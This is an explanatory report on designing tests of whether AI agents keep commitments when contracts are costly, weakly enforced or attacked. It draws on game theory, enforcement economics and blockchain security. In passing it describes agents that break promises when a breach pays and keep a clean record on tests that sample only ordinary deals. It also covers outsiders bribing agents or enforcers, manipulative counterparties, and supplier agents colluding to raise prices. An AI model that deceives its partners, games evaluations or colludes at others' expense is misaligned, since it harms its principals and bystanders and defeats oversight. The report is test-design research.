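# Testing whether AI agents can coordinate when commitments are costly, weakly enforced and under attack

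## What a commitment is, and why tests tend to assume it holds

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that carry out tasks for a person or organisation, which economists call the agent's principal. Some buy, sell and negotiate. Two agents with different principals can often do better for both principals by working together, but usually only if at least one agent can rely on what the other will do later. A commitment is an undertaking about future action that others can rely on to the extent that breaking it is impossible or would leave whoever made it worse off. Most tests of cooperation among AI agents either provide commitments that cost nothing and never fail, or provide none.

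Suppose a hospital and a rural clinic each leave their purchasing to an AI agent. Each needs 100 sensor kits, which would cost it $6,000 if it bought them separately. A supplier offers 200 kits for $10,000, half with the hospital's connector and half with the clinic's, on a single invoice payable in advance. The hospital's agent is to pay the invoice, and the clinic's agent promises to pay the hospital $5,000 on delivery. The hospital and the clinic would each save $1,000.

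Once the hospital has paid the invoice, though, the clinic's agent has little reason to pay its full $5,000 share. The clinic's kits don't fit the hospital's machines and would fetch perhaps $1,500 from a dealer, so the hospital does better to accept even $2,000 from the clinic. The clinic then saves $4,000 compared with buying alone, while the hospital has spent a net $8,000 on kits it could have bought alone for $6,000. A hospital agent that foresees this won't pay the invoice, so both sides buy alone and lose the joint saving of $2,000.

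Economists call this the hold-up problem. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016), explaining Oliver Williamson's work, traces it to investments that are worth much less in any other use, which leave the investor exposed in later bargaining if the contract is incomplete. Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, argued more broadly that all exchange is sequential, because some time always passes between one side's performance and the other's. A borrower can keep the loan, and an employer can withhold the wage. Even if both parties know the deal is good, it fails unless the one who performs last can commit beforehand to doing so.

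*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to language-model agents. It argues that a promise between such agents is only cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. An operator can start or delete an agent at will, so the agent may lack the lasting reputation that keeps human traders honest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how interacting AI systems can go wrong, also predicts that such agents will be trusted little by default. The argument is weaker when an agent acts for a known principal, since the hospital can sue the clinic, and stronger when nobody can tell whose agent it is.

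### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory a game is any situation in which each player chooses an action and each player's result, the payoff, depends on what all of them choose. The hold-up story becomes a game with two-sided temptation if both parties have something to send. Let the hospital and the clinic each hold a surplus item worth 1 to itself and 2 to the other, and let both decide tonight, without seeing the other's choice, whether to ship it. The hospital's payoff stands first in each cell:

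| | Clinic ships (cooperates) | Clinic keeps (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital ships (cooperates)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Hospital keeps (defects)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the same numbers that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used to test six language models. If the clinic ships, the hospital gets 3 by keeping its item and 2 by shipping it. If the clinic keeps, the hospital gets 1 by keeping and 0 by shipping. The hospital therefore gets 1 more by keeping, whatever the clinic does, and the same is true for the clinic. So both keep and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had shipped.

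Both players defecting is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both cooperating isn't one, since either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. A game like this, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma. Letting one side move first doesn't help here, because the second mover still prefers 3 to 2 and the first mover can predict that.

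Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the players already know everything about the game, so neither better understanding nor conversation removes the incentive to defect. Tewolde and colleagues told six language models to maximise their own points and gave them no way to bind themselves. Five of the models defected almost always, while the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

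### Which commitments solve it

A commitment device is whatever gives a commitment its force. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which change an action's payoff (by adding a penalty, say), from "hard" ones, which remove the action, as when an invading army burns its boats so that it can't retreat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls a commitment credible when other parties believe that its maker will follow through. A commitment can have force without being credible, since a deposit that nobody can verify binds its owner but persuades no one, and people may also believe a promise that nothing enforces.

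Two further distinctions from Dafoe and colleagues matter more for the dilemma. A commitment is unilateral if one party can make it alone, and multilateral if it takes effect only when several consent. It is unconditional if it commits a party to an action whatever happens, and conditional if the action depends on events or on what others do.

An unconditional commitment does not help the hospital. If it hands its parcel to a courier with orders to deliver it whatever happens, the clinic gets 2 for shipping its own item and 3 for keeping it, so the clinic keeps it. The hospital then gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have had with no commitment. If the hospital instead commits to keeping its item, nothing changes, because the clinic already expected that.

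Now suppose the courier is told to deliver the hospital's parcel if and only if the clinic's parcel has arrived. The clinic gets 2 if it ships and 1 if it keeps its parcel, since the hospital's parcel then goes back. So the clinic ships, and both get 2. Only the hospital has had to bind itself, but the device has to find out what the clinic did and stop the hospital from taking its parcel back once the clinic has shipped. The device needs force for the second task, because the hospital would gain 1 by breaking its word at that point. If the device is a penalty, it has to outweigh that gain even after allowing for the chance that nobody collects it.

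Unconditional commitments do work in other games. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. If one driver visibly cannot turn the wheel, the other's best reply is to swerve. Agents can use commitments for threats and extortion as well as for promises, which is why *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats commitment as a dual-use ability.

Conditional commitments are more useful for cooperation than unconditional ones, but harder to build, because the maker has to bind itself to a whole pattern of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most of the conditional devices societies have are multilateral, like legal contracts. One practical reason to prefer joint terms is that separate promises can be satisfied without any cooperation. If the hospital and the clinic each promise to ship only if the other does, both promises hold even when neither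 ships. A single agreement that both will ship doesn't allow that outcome.

### The assumption, and the objection to it

Perfect commitment is easy to provide in a simulated game because the experimenter writes the rules. A contract (agreed terms that change the parties' payoffs or transfers according to what they do) can be code that always runs. In the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, the payments named in a contract are always made, and a mediator (a third party to which players may hand their decision) always acts for them by a published rule. In the board game that Wyse and colleagues built, contracted transfers of chips happen automatically, and under the chip contract written as code, a player who can't supply a promised chip scores zero. Neither test charges the agents for making the agreement. By contrast, in tests such as *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents announce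 their intentions but don't have to follow them.

Starting from perfect commitment is reasonable, because agents that can't find or accept a sensible contract under flawless enforcement won't do so when enforcement is weaker. Failure in such a test is therefore much more informative than success, which doesn't show what the agents would do if enforcement cost money or sometimes broke down.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) objects that much research on cooperative AI assumes that agents can commit credibly to running a certain program, that one agent can know how another learns, or that an honest central mediator will coordinate them. In deployment, someone has to vouch for each of these. An agent's owner may not want to reveal its parameters, for privacy or commercial reasons, and so may ask a mediator to certify them. The mediator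 can then take a bribe to certify false parameters at little risk, because no single agent can prove the cheating.

Their worked example is a crossing with two cars and a signal that tells each driver to go fast, go with caution or stop. If both obey, the signal's random draws give each driver 4.3 on average. A driver who bribes the signal's operator to be waved through every time gets 7, and the other gets 2. The driver could therefore pay a bribe of about 2 per draw and still gain, and since the draws are supposed to be random, a favourable draw isn't proof of bribery. Drivers may also disobey the signal, because on some draws a driver would gain 1 by doing so. The scheme therefore needs a further commitment, such as forfeiting more than 1 for disobedience.

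The paper's real cases come from blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Programs on these ledgers, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Smart contracts are commitment devices in daily use, and their mediators are the block producers, who decide which transactions enter the ledger and in what order. A block producer can see a pending trade, simulate its effect, and insert its own trade just before or after it to take part of the value. The trader then loses money even though the smart contract runs exactly as written. Agents may also feed false information into a sound commitment, or flood the network so that a rival's commitment never arrives. One person may pose as many participants, which is easier with software than with people.

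Sun and colleagues therefore called for empirical tests of whether AI agents can coordinate across a wide range of games using commitment devices with real limits, and whether the agents can withstand attacks on those devices. They also proposed running these tests on blockchains, where the incentives and adversaries already exist.

The authors worked at Flashbots, the Ethereum Foundation, Pantera Capital and Imperial College London, and the first three have a stake in blockchains. The paper reports no experiment, and the attackers in its cases are people and purpose-built trading bots. It is unclear how far the pattern carries over to language-model agents that buy sensor kits under ordinary contract law. But the criticism of the research assumptions doesn't depend on blockchains, because a mediator who can be bribed is a problem in any setting.

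### Cost, weak enforcement and attack

"Real-world constraints" covers three different troubles, and the sensor deal shows why a test should keep them apart.

*Cost.* An escrow service, which holds the clinic's payment until the kits arrive, would save the deal if it charged each side $300, because both would still gain. At $1,200 each, the deal would not go ahead, even though every promise in it would have been kept. Cryptographic devices also add computing time. Sun and colleagues cited a 10- to 20-fold increase, as of 2023, to prove that a neural network as small as GPT-2 had run as claimed.

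*Imperfect enforcement.* If the clinic instead puts up a $4,000 deposit that it is certain to lose by breaking its promise, the $3,000 it would gain isn't worth it. If it would lose the deposit only half the time, its expected loss is $2,000, so it breaks the promise. Enforcement can also wrongly take the deposit of a clinic that paid on time, which gives honest parties a reason not to sign. Sun and colleagues say that most deployed systems watch for breaches and punish them afterwards. They think this is inadequate when a rare breach is hugely profitable, and cite one incident that cost $20 million.

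*Adversaries with large stakes.* A competitor might pay the clinic's agent to walk away, bribe someone at the escrow service, or jam the service's system on the day the payment is due. Unreliable enforcement fails at random, but an attacker chooses where to spend money and targets the weakest part on which the most value depends. The same device may therefore be safe for a $5,000 payment and quite unsafe for one of $5 million. A test that only draws failures at random will miss this.

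### What coordination includes

According to Greif, parties can exchange only if they recognise that it would benefit them and are able to commit to it. When testing agents, it helps to distinguish four steps, which are finding a deal, committing to it, carrying it out and recovering from a breach. An overall score doesn't show which step failed. Two agents may each buy alone because they never discovered that they could order jointly or because they distrusted each other's promises, and these failures need different remedies.

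An agent can also fail to carry out a deal without acting in bad faith. In one version of the game that Wyse and colleagues use, a player who has promised to pay for a partner's move may refuse, or may have run out of chips. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with language-model agents that promise things their deployment gives them no means of doing, so they are certain to fail from the moment they promise. This report counts both refusal and inability as breach. A penalty may deter refusal, but it can't supply the missing chips. At best, the agent learns to check what it can do before it promises.

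Recovery is what happens after a breach: compensation, new terms, a return to cooperation, or a decision to deal with someone else. Theory often leaves this stage out. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators and repeated play can all support cooperation, but their proof relies on strategies in which any deviation returns everyone to the worse outcome, possibly for good. If enforcement is free of errors and nobody interferes, that threat never has to be carried out. If breaches happen by accident, or an outsider pays for deliberate ones, carrying out the threat would forfeit every later gain, and agents that could renegotiate would do better.

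## Turning cost, enforcement and attack into numbers

Five numbers can add cost, weak enforcement and an attacker to the shipping game. Suppose the hospital and the clinic can sign a contract to ship, which takes effect only if both sign. Each then pays an arrangement cost c, whatever happens next. A party that withholds its item breaks the contract and, with enforcement probability p, loses a penalty F. A party that ships keeps the contract but may still lose F by mistake, at the wrongful penalty rate q. An outsider may offer a party a bribe B to break the contract. If either side refuses to sign, neither pays anything, both withhold their items and each gets 1, as before.

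### The two conditions

Once both have signed, and if the clinic is going to keep the contract, the hospital gets on average

- 2 − c − qF by keeping it
- 3 − c − pF + B by breaking it.

Keeping is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. The cost c appears in both and cancels, which leaves

(p − q)F ≥ 1 + B.

The left side is the average extra penalty for a breach. The right side is the gain from a breach, which is 1 from withholding the item, plus the bribe. The condition is the same if the clinic is going to break the contract, because withholding still gains the hospital 1, by giving it 1 instead of 0. The contract's cost, c, cancels out, so an expensive contract is no safer than a cheap one with the same penalty.

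The cost matters one step earlier, when the hospital decides whether to sign at all. If both sides would keep the contract, signing beats mutual defection when

2 − c − qF ≥ 1.

The first condition comes from the economics of law enforcement. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) separate the chance that anyone investigates from the two mistakes an investigation can make: letting a guilty party off and convicting an innocent one. Both mistakes weaken deterrence by the same amount. Convicting the innocent weakens it because a party that may lose its deposit even if it keeps its word has less to lose by breaking it.

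If enforcement is perfect and nobody offers a bribe, the penalty only has to exceed the gain from defecting. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) works this case out for contracts in which a defector forfeits something that nobody receives. In its example, two suspects get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing therefore saves one year if the other suspect is silent and five if the other confesses. A contract that adds six years for confessing makes silence best in both cases. A penalty of three years would make joint silence an equilibrium, but joint confession would remain one too. Both gains are 1 in the shipping game, but they may differ in another game, so a tester who swaps one in has to check the penalty against the larger gain.

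Fligler also finds that signing is the dominant choice if the contract binds only once everyone has signed. This result holds only if the contract is free and never punishes the wrong party. When c and q are above zero, some contracts aren't worth signing.

### A worked example

Let c = 0.2, F = 4, p = 0.5 and q = 0.05. An auditor would produce these values of p and q by checking half of all deals, catching every breach in those deals and wrongly convicting one in ten of the honest parties it checks.

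Keeping the contract gives the hospital 2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.6. Breaking it without a bribe gives 3 − 0.2 − 2 = 0.8. So the hospital should keep the contract for any bribe up to 0.8, and it should sign, because 1.6 is more than the 1 it gets otherwise.

If p falls to 0.2, perhaps because breaches have become harder to prove, and the other values stay the same, breaking the commitment yields 3 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 2.0, while keeping it yields 1.6. The agent therefore does better by breaking it, even if nobody offers a bribe.

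A larger penalty could fix this, but only within limits, because raising F helps meet one condition and makes the other harder to meet. At p = 0.2, the penalty must be at least 1/0.15, or about 6.7, to make keeping the commitment worthwhile. Above 16, the average loss from wrongful penalties makes signing worse than mutual defection. If p drops below about 0.11, no penalty meets both conditions, so a lack of cooperation there is evidence about the enforcement rather than the agents.

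### The same deposit on a larger deal

If p returns to 0.5 and every payoff in the game is multiplied by ten, with c and F unchanged, mutual shipping brings 20 each and mutual withholding 10. Breaking the contract now gains the hospital 10 before penalties, but still adds an average of only 1.8 in penalties. The hospital gets 27.8 by breaking the contract and 19.6 by keeping it. Better detection wouldn't help, because the hospital would lose only 4 even if it were certain to lose its deposit. At these values of p and q, the deposit would have to be more than 22.

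This matters most when large deals are rare. Suppose one deal in a hundred is ten times the usual size. A deposit that costs a breaker 1.8 exceeds the average gain from breach, which is 1.09 per deal, but not the gain of 10 on the large deal. A self-interested agent will therefore keep its word on the ninety-nine ordinary deals and break it on the large one. Its honest partner gains 0.6 on each ordinary deal, or 59.4 in all, and loses 10.4 on the large one compared with mutual defection, so it is still ahead. If the rare deal were a hundred times the usual size, the partner would lose 100.4 on it and be worse off than if it had never signed anything.

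Sun and colleagues warn about rare, hugely profitable breaches. An agent that waits for a chance to commit one would have a perfect record on a test that samples only ordinary deals.

### A map of what a self-interested agent should do

The conditions divide the possible settings into three regions. In the first, a self-interested agent should sign the commitment and keep it, in the second it should sign and break it, and in the third it should refuse to sign. The table varies the worked example one feature at a time. The last column assumes that any bribe is the same for both parties.

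| Setting | Sign and keep | Sign and break | Refuse | Best against a partner that keeps | Each party's payoff if both sign and break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1 | sign and keep | −1.2 |
| Bribe of 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1 | sign and break | 0.3 |
| p = 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1 | sign and break | 0 |
| c = 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1 | refuse | −2.2 |
| q = 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | refuse | −1.2 |
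| Payoffs ten times larger | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10 | sign and break | 7.8 |

Without such a map, a tester would count refusals at c = 1.2 and q = 0.3 as failures to cooperate, even though refusing a bad contract is correct and an agent that signed it should score lower. The map also shows what score to expect from perfect play. If 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates at no cost, two agents that handle the worked example perfectly score only 0.6, because the contract's cost and errors account for the other 0.4.

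Signing and breaking is the right choice only against a partner that will keep its side. If both parties can see that breaking gives the higher payoff, each should expect the other to break too, and in all three such rows that leaves them worse off than refusing. So at p = 0.2 a self-interested agent should sign with a trusting partner and refuse a partner that reasons as it does. (The exception is when both parties could collect a bribe of more than c + pF for breaking, which is 2.2 in the worked example. They would then gain by signing contracts just to break them.) The tester therefore has to decide who the partner is, and what the agent knows about it, before calling any choice a mistake.

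A refusal to sign in the sign-and-keep region also needs careful interpretation. Tewolde and colleagues note that rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium under their mechanism, however good the contract is, because one signature alone has no effect. If the agent can see that a scripted partner has already signed, this equilibrium no longer explains a refusal.

### Whether keeping survives among cheats and free-riders

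The map covers one decision by one agent that calculates correctly. Other research uses models to study which habits would spread in a population whose members simply copy whoever is earning more. A test should also include some of the agent types in those models.

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) simulated 100 players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Some propose a contract, pay to set it up, and refuse to play with anyone who declines. The others are plain cooperators, plain defectors, "fake committers" who accept a contract, defect and then owe the proposer compensation, and free-riders who cooperate under a contract but never pay for one. Proposers came to dominate if the arrangement cost was at most about two-thirds of the net gain from mutual cooperation and the compensation roughly covered that cost plus the cost of cooperating. Raising compensation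 further made little difference, but raising the arrangement cost let the free-riders take over.

If proposers can insist on sharing the cost, it can rise to twice the net gain. Each party's share is then at most its own net gain, which is also the limit on c in the signing condition when q is zero. Although free-riders are a nuisance, proposers who can't tell in advance who will accept an agreement need an alliance with them to isolate defectors, according to *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*.

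Han and colleagues also note that if a cheat sometimes escapes, the relevant quantity is the compensation multiplied by the chance of receiving it. This corresponds to pF in the shipping game, except that the money goes to the victim instead of being forfeited. If penalties go to the partner, two honest parties receive on average as much in wrongful penalties as they pay, so wrongful penalties no longer make the contract less attractive to sign. The condition for keeping the contract stays the same. However, each party now gains from accusing the other falsely, which could raise q.

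*Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) comes closer still to the model here. Its payoffs are those of the shipping game with 1 subtracted from each, the parties share the arrangement cost, and an institution punishes every breach. Its eight strategies differ in whether a player accepts the contract, whether it cooperates under one, and whether it cooperates without one. A strategy of signing the contract, keeping it, and defecting when there is none is not outcompeted if the penalty is above 1 and each party's share of the cost is below 1. Those are the two conditions above at p = 1 and q = 0. At a penalty of 0.5, the population ended up either signing contracts and breaking them or refusing to sign.

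Han then let the institution spend the same money on rewarding those who keep the contract. With a budget of 2 per player, each party's share of the cost could now reach 3. A reward makes signing more attractive than refusing, whereas a penalty doesn't affect someone who refuses to sign. The comparison is somewhat biased towards rewards because it assumes a unit of reward costs the institution no more than a unit of punishment. Han points out that rewards may become expensive once most people comply.

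These results come from simulated populations in which strategies spread by copying, and a language model reading a contract may behave differently. The simulations are more useful to a tester as a source of partners for the agent than as predictions of its behaviour. An agent that does well with an honest signatory may do badly with a fake committer, or with a partner who signs only when someone else pays.

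### The attacker's side of the sum

The keeping condition also shows how much an outsider has to pay a party to breach. In the worked example, this is slightly more than 0.8, so a competitor that would gain 3 from the deal's collapse will pay it, but one that would gain 0.5 won't.

Blockchain security researchers use the same comparison. On many blockchains, the participants who vote on what the ledger records, called validators, must first deposit money, their stake, which they can lose for cheating. *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024) describes the usual reasoning for one common family of voting rules. Attackers who get the network to confirm two conflicting records lose at least a third of all the stake, so the system counts as secure if the attack would earn less than that. With 900 validators each staking 32 ether (Ethereum's currency), that third would be 9,600 ether.

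*STAKESURE* (2024) defines both quantities more carefully. The cost of corruption is the least that any adversary must lose to carry out any successful attack, and the profit from corruption is the most that an adversary could extract. Bribing a party to the contract is only one possible attack. Suppose a clerk at the escrow service would lose the evidence for a bribe of 0.3, which lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2. The hospital would then break the contract without being bribed, so the attacker would pay 0.3 for a breach that appeared to cost 0.8. A test should therefore compare the attack budget with the cost of the cheapest successful attack.

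The profit is harder to bound because it may come from outside the game. Fligler's contracts withstand groups of players who deviate together and share the proceeds, provided that cooperation yields the largest total payoff, but that total doesn't include an outsider's bribe. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) also excludes an attacker's gains elsewhere, such as a bet that the currency will fall, in judging whether an attack leaves the attacker worse off. It distinguishes two ways an attack can be expensive. The currency may collapse, which ruins honest holders along with the attacker, or the system may identify the attackers and confiscate their stake alone. Only confiscation resembles a penalty with a high p and a low q.

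### What the model leaves out

Both conditions use averages, so they ignore risk aversion. If the penalty is ten times larger and p and q are both ten times smaller, neither condition changes. But an honest signatory then has a 1-in-200 chance of losing 40 instead of a 1-in-20 chance of losing 4, and an agent that dislikes large losses may reasonably refuse to sign. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that fines on risk-averse people should generally stay below the maximum, especially if innocent people sometimes pay them. A tester can avoid this problem by telling the agent to maximise its average score. If the agent will spend a real owner's money, the instructions should include the owner's attitude to risk.

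**Repeated dealings.** At p = 0.2, a breach earns 0.4 more than keeping the contract. But if the partner would then never sign again, the breaker also gives up 0.6 on every later deal. Tewolde and colleagues continued their repeated games with probability 0.8 after each round, which means four more rounds on average. The breaker would therefore lose 2.4 to gain 0.4, so it should keep the contract. If breaches can happen by accident, however, the same threat can end deals that both sides meant to keep. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, found that players in a repeated dilemma tend to answer a failed agreement by defecting from then on. Agreements could survive even frequent mistakes if players could make a costly apology and be forgiven.

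**Unknown p.** In the worked example, with no bribe, keeping the contract is worthwhile only if p is at least 0.3. An agent that estimates p at 0.2 when it is really 0.5 will break the contract and usually end up worse off because its estimate was wrong. An agent that has the correct p and still breaks the contract has made a different error. To tell these errors apart, the tester should either state p or record the agent's estimate.

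**Limited liability** caps a penalty at what the agent has. If the hospital's agent controls only 1.5, a nominal penalty of 4 is really 1.5. The extra penalty for breach then averages less than 0.7, so the agent gains by breaking its commitment. A deposit paid in advance solves this problem and also covers anonymous agents that nobody can sue, but the money it ties up adds to c.

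## Choosing what to measure and how many runs to make

Suppose two agents sign 100 contracts on the terms of the worked example (c = 0.2, F = 4, p = 0.5 and q = 0.05). Both sides ship in 80 of them, for a joint payoff of 4 per contract. Only one side ships in 15, for a joint payoff of 3, and neither ships in the other 5, for a joint payoff of 2. The average joint payoff is 3.75 per contract.

To compare that average with results from other games, a tester can convert it to a normalised joint payoff, which is 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates:

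(average joint payoff − joint payoff if all defect) ÷ (joint payoff if all cooperate − joint payoff if all defect)

Here the score is (3.75 − 2) ÷ (4 − 2), or 0.875. But the two agents paid 0.4 per deal to set up the contracts, which lowers the average to 3.35 and the score to 0.675. On average, penalties for the 25 breaches cost the breakers another 50 in total, and mistaken penalties cost the honest parties 35. If nobody receives that money, the average falls to 2.5 and the score to 0.25. The score stays at 0.675 if each penalty goes to the partner, because the joint total doesn't change.

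A tester should report the score both before these deductions (0.875), which measures how the agents behaved, and after them (0.25), which measures what the contract was worth to the agents. Even perfect play would score only 0.6 after deductions under these terms. A tester who looked only at the score before deductions would always prefer the strictest enforcement, however large the deductions.

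### Who gained and who broke what

The joint payoff doesn't show how the parties divided it. If the clinic committed all 15 of the one-sided breaches, it averaged 2.10 per deal before costs and the hospital averaged 1.65. Each would have got 1 by defecting, so the clinic took 63% of the gain. If the two had breached equally often, each would have averaged 1.875, and the joint payoff would have been the same. The results should therefore report each party's share of the gain separately, so that readers can distinguish an agent that exploits its partners from one that occasionally slips.

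The joint gain can be split unevenly even when nobody breaks a promise. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents that arrange meetings or buy goods for a user. In the buying tasks, the buyer and the seller each have a private limit price, and any price between the limits produces the same joint gain. The benchmark's "outcome optimality" is the fraction of that gain the agent secures for its user. It is 1 if the agent pays the seller's limit price and 0 if it pays the buyer's. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always closed a deal, so they would have looked like excellent cooperators on joint payoff alone, but their outcome optimality was at or near zero.

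The tester needs to measure separately how often the agent signs a contract when signing is the best reply to its partner and how often it signs when refusing would be better, because a single signing rate combines the two cases. An agent that signs everything scores 100% on both rates and evidently pays no attention to the terms.

**Breach.** The breach rate should be the number of breaches divided by the number of opportunities to commit one. The 100 deals contained 200 promises and 25 breaches, so the rate is 12.5%, although 20% of the deals contained a breach. The denominator matters most for cautious agents. An agent that signs 10 of 100 contracts and breaks 5 has broken only 5% of the contracts it was offered, but half of those it signed.

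An agent can also keep its breach rate low by signing only contracts that are easy to keep. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) faces a similar problem because it measures separately whether an agent clears a task's first hurdle and how well it scores afterwards. Analysing only the runs that clear the hurdle can bias the estimates, since those runs are selected by their outcome, so the paper reports results with and without the runs that fail. A commitment test can go further by starting some runs with the contract already signed, so that every agent faces the same promises.

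To tell whether an agent broke a commitment by choice or because it couldn't keep it, the tester can log what each agent holds when its obligation falls due. An agent that has the item and withholds it has chosen to breach, unless it misunderstood the terms. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for misbehaving agents, checks whether the agent understood the situation, because some models act without appearing to understand it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for agents that understand a constraint and violate it because that improves a performance target.

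A practical check is to repeat the run with a penalty so high that the agent can't gain from a breach. If the agent now ships, it probably withheld earlier because of the incentive. If it still withholds, it more likely made a mistake or was unable to ship.

Stated reasons are weaker evidence. *M3-BENCH* (2026) scores an agent's explanation from 0 to 1 on eight dimensions, including self-interest, reciprocity and intent to deceive, with 0.5 for weak or generic support. But the reasons an agent gives may not be what produced its choice, and some agents give none. Tewolde and colleagues had to leave one of their six models out of a similar analysis because they had told it to answer without explaining itself.

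**The wrongful penalty rate** is the number of parties penalised after keeping a contract, divided by the number that kept one. Measuring it requires a record of what each party did, separate from the enforcer's findings. In the 100 deals, the enforcer would collect about 21 penalties, about 9 of them from parties that had kept their contracts. A tester who counted every penalty as a breach would therefore be wrong about two times in five, even though the enforcer wrongly penalises only one in twenty of the parties that keep their contracts.

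### Attack budgets and people outside the deal

In the worked example, a self-interested hospital keeps its contract for any bribe up to 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 will therefore do no damage in a test, while one with a budget of 1 will make the deal collapse. The tester should try several budgets and report the loss at each one, compared with a budget of zero. The damage per unit spent is also worth reporting. Here a bribe of just over 0.8 leaves the hospital about as well off as before but lowers the clinic's payoff from 1.6 to −0.4, a loss of 2.

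An agent can also avoid attacks by refusing to deal, so measuring the loss alone isn't enough. Microsoft ran its agents against counterparties that tried to manipulate them, and reported both how often the agents refused and how well they did when they engaged. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents rarely refused manipulative requests for meetings, and those that engaged got substantially worse times for their users. The agents refused more often when buying. A test of commitments should also measure how often the agent refuses honest partners, because an agent that refuses everyone avoids attacks but doesn't help its user.

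Every measure so far covers only the parties to the deal. Suppose two suppliers' agents agree to raise the price of a sensor kit from $50 to $60. Each kit costs the suppliers $40, and sales drop from 200 to 180. The suppliers' joint profit rises from $2,000 to $3,600, which a joint-payoff score records as successful coordination. But the remaining buyers pay $1,800 more in total, which exceeds the suppliers' $1,600 gain, and some customers go without a kit. If one supplier broke the agreement and cut its price, the score would count that as a failure.

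Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods for sustaining cooperation could support collusion of this kind. A test can detect such collusion only if it includes people outside the contract and measures their payoffs. Those payoffs should be reported separately from the parties' payoffs, because a single total would not show whether the parties gained by making outsiders worse off.

### Why a score depends on the other agents

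In the shipping game, an agent that always cooperates gets 2 per round in a population of cooperators and 0 in a population of defectors. Tewolde and colleagues point out that any measure of an agent's performance in games of this type depends on the population it plays in.

Suppose a test of the worked example's contract includes a keeper, which signs and ships; a breaker, which signs but withholds; and a refuser, which withholds and never signs. The table gives the average payoff of the agent in each row.

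| | Against keeper | Against breaker | Against refuser | Average | Deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeper** | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
| **Breaker** | 0.8 | −1.2 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.94 |
| **Refuser** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.32 |

In self-play, where each agent meets only a copy of itself, the keeper comes first with 1.6. In average cross-play, where each agent meets every agent in the test equally often, the refuser comes first with 1. Self-play suits a company that will use one model for both sides of a deal. Average cross-play suits an agent that will meet a variety of other agents, provided that the mix in the test resembles the mix it will meet in use.

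**Replicator dynamics** changes the mix of agents in the population over time. Each agent starts with an equal share, and at every step the agents with higher payoffs gain share from the others, as if owners were switching to agents that earned more. Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps and then scored each model against the final population. In the example, breakers earn the least, so their share shrinks first. Keepers also earn more than refusers once they outnumber breakers by more than 7 to 3, and in the end almost every agent is a keeper earning 1.6.

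The result depends on the contract as much as on the agents. If the enforcement probability drops from 0.5 to 0.2, breakers always earn more than keepers, so the keepers disappear. With nobody left to exploit, breakers earn less than refusers, and most of the population ends up refusing to sign.

Another weakness of average cross-play is that it changes with the number of similar agents in the test. If the tester adds two near-copies of the keeper, perhaps because one developer has released three versions of the same model, the keeper's average rises from 0.73 to 1.08, above the refuser's, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

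Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, designed a score that copies can't change. Imagine a coordinator that tells two owners which agents to use, drawing each pair of agents from a distribution σ that both owners know. An owner could ignore the coordinator and always use agent x. The average gain from doing so is

r(x) = Σ σ(a) × [G(x, partner's agent in a) − G(a)],

where the sum runs over every pair of agents a and G is the owner's payoff. If no agent offers a positive gain, neither owner has a reason to ignore the coordinator, and σ is what game theorists call a coarse correlated equilibrium. The method looks for the σ that makes the largest of these gains as low as possible. It fixes the ratings of the agents that reach that largest value, then repeats the search for the remaining ones. Ratings are never above zero, and a higher rating is better.

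In the example, the coordinator has both owners use keepers in 7 draws out of 13. In the other 6, it pairs a refuser with a breaker, and each owner gets the refuser half the time. An owner who follows these instructions averages 1.32. One who always uses a keeper, or always uses a refuser, averages 1.00, so both agents are rated −0.32. One who always uses a breaker averages 0.38, so the breaker is rated −0.94. The tie between keeper and refuser makes sense because a keeper is the best agent against keepers and a refuser is the best against breakers. Adding copies of the keeper doesn't change any of the three ratings.

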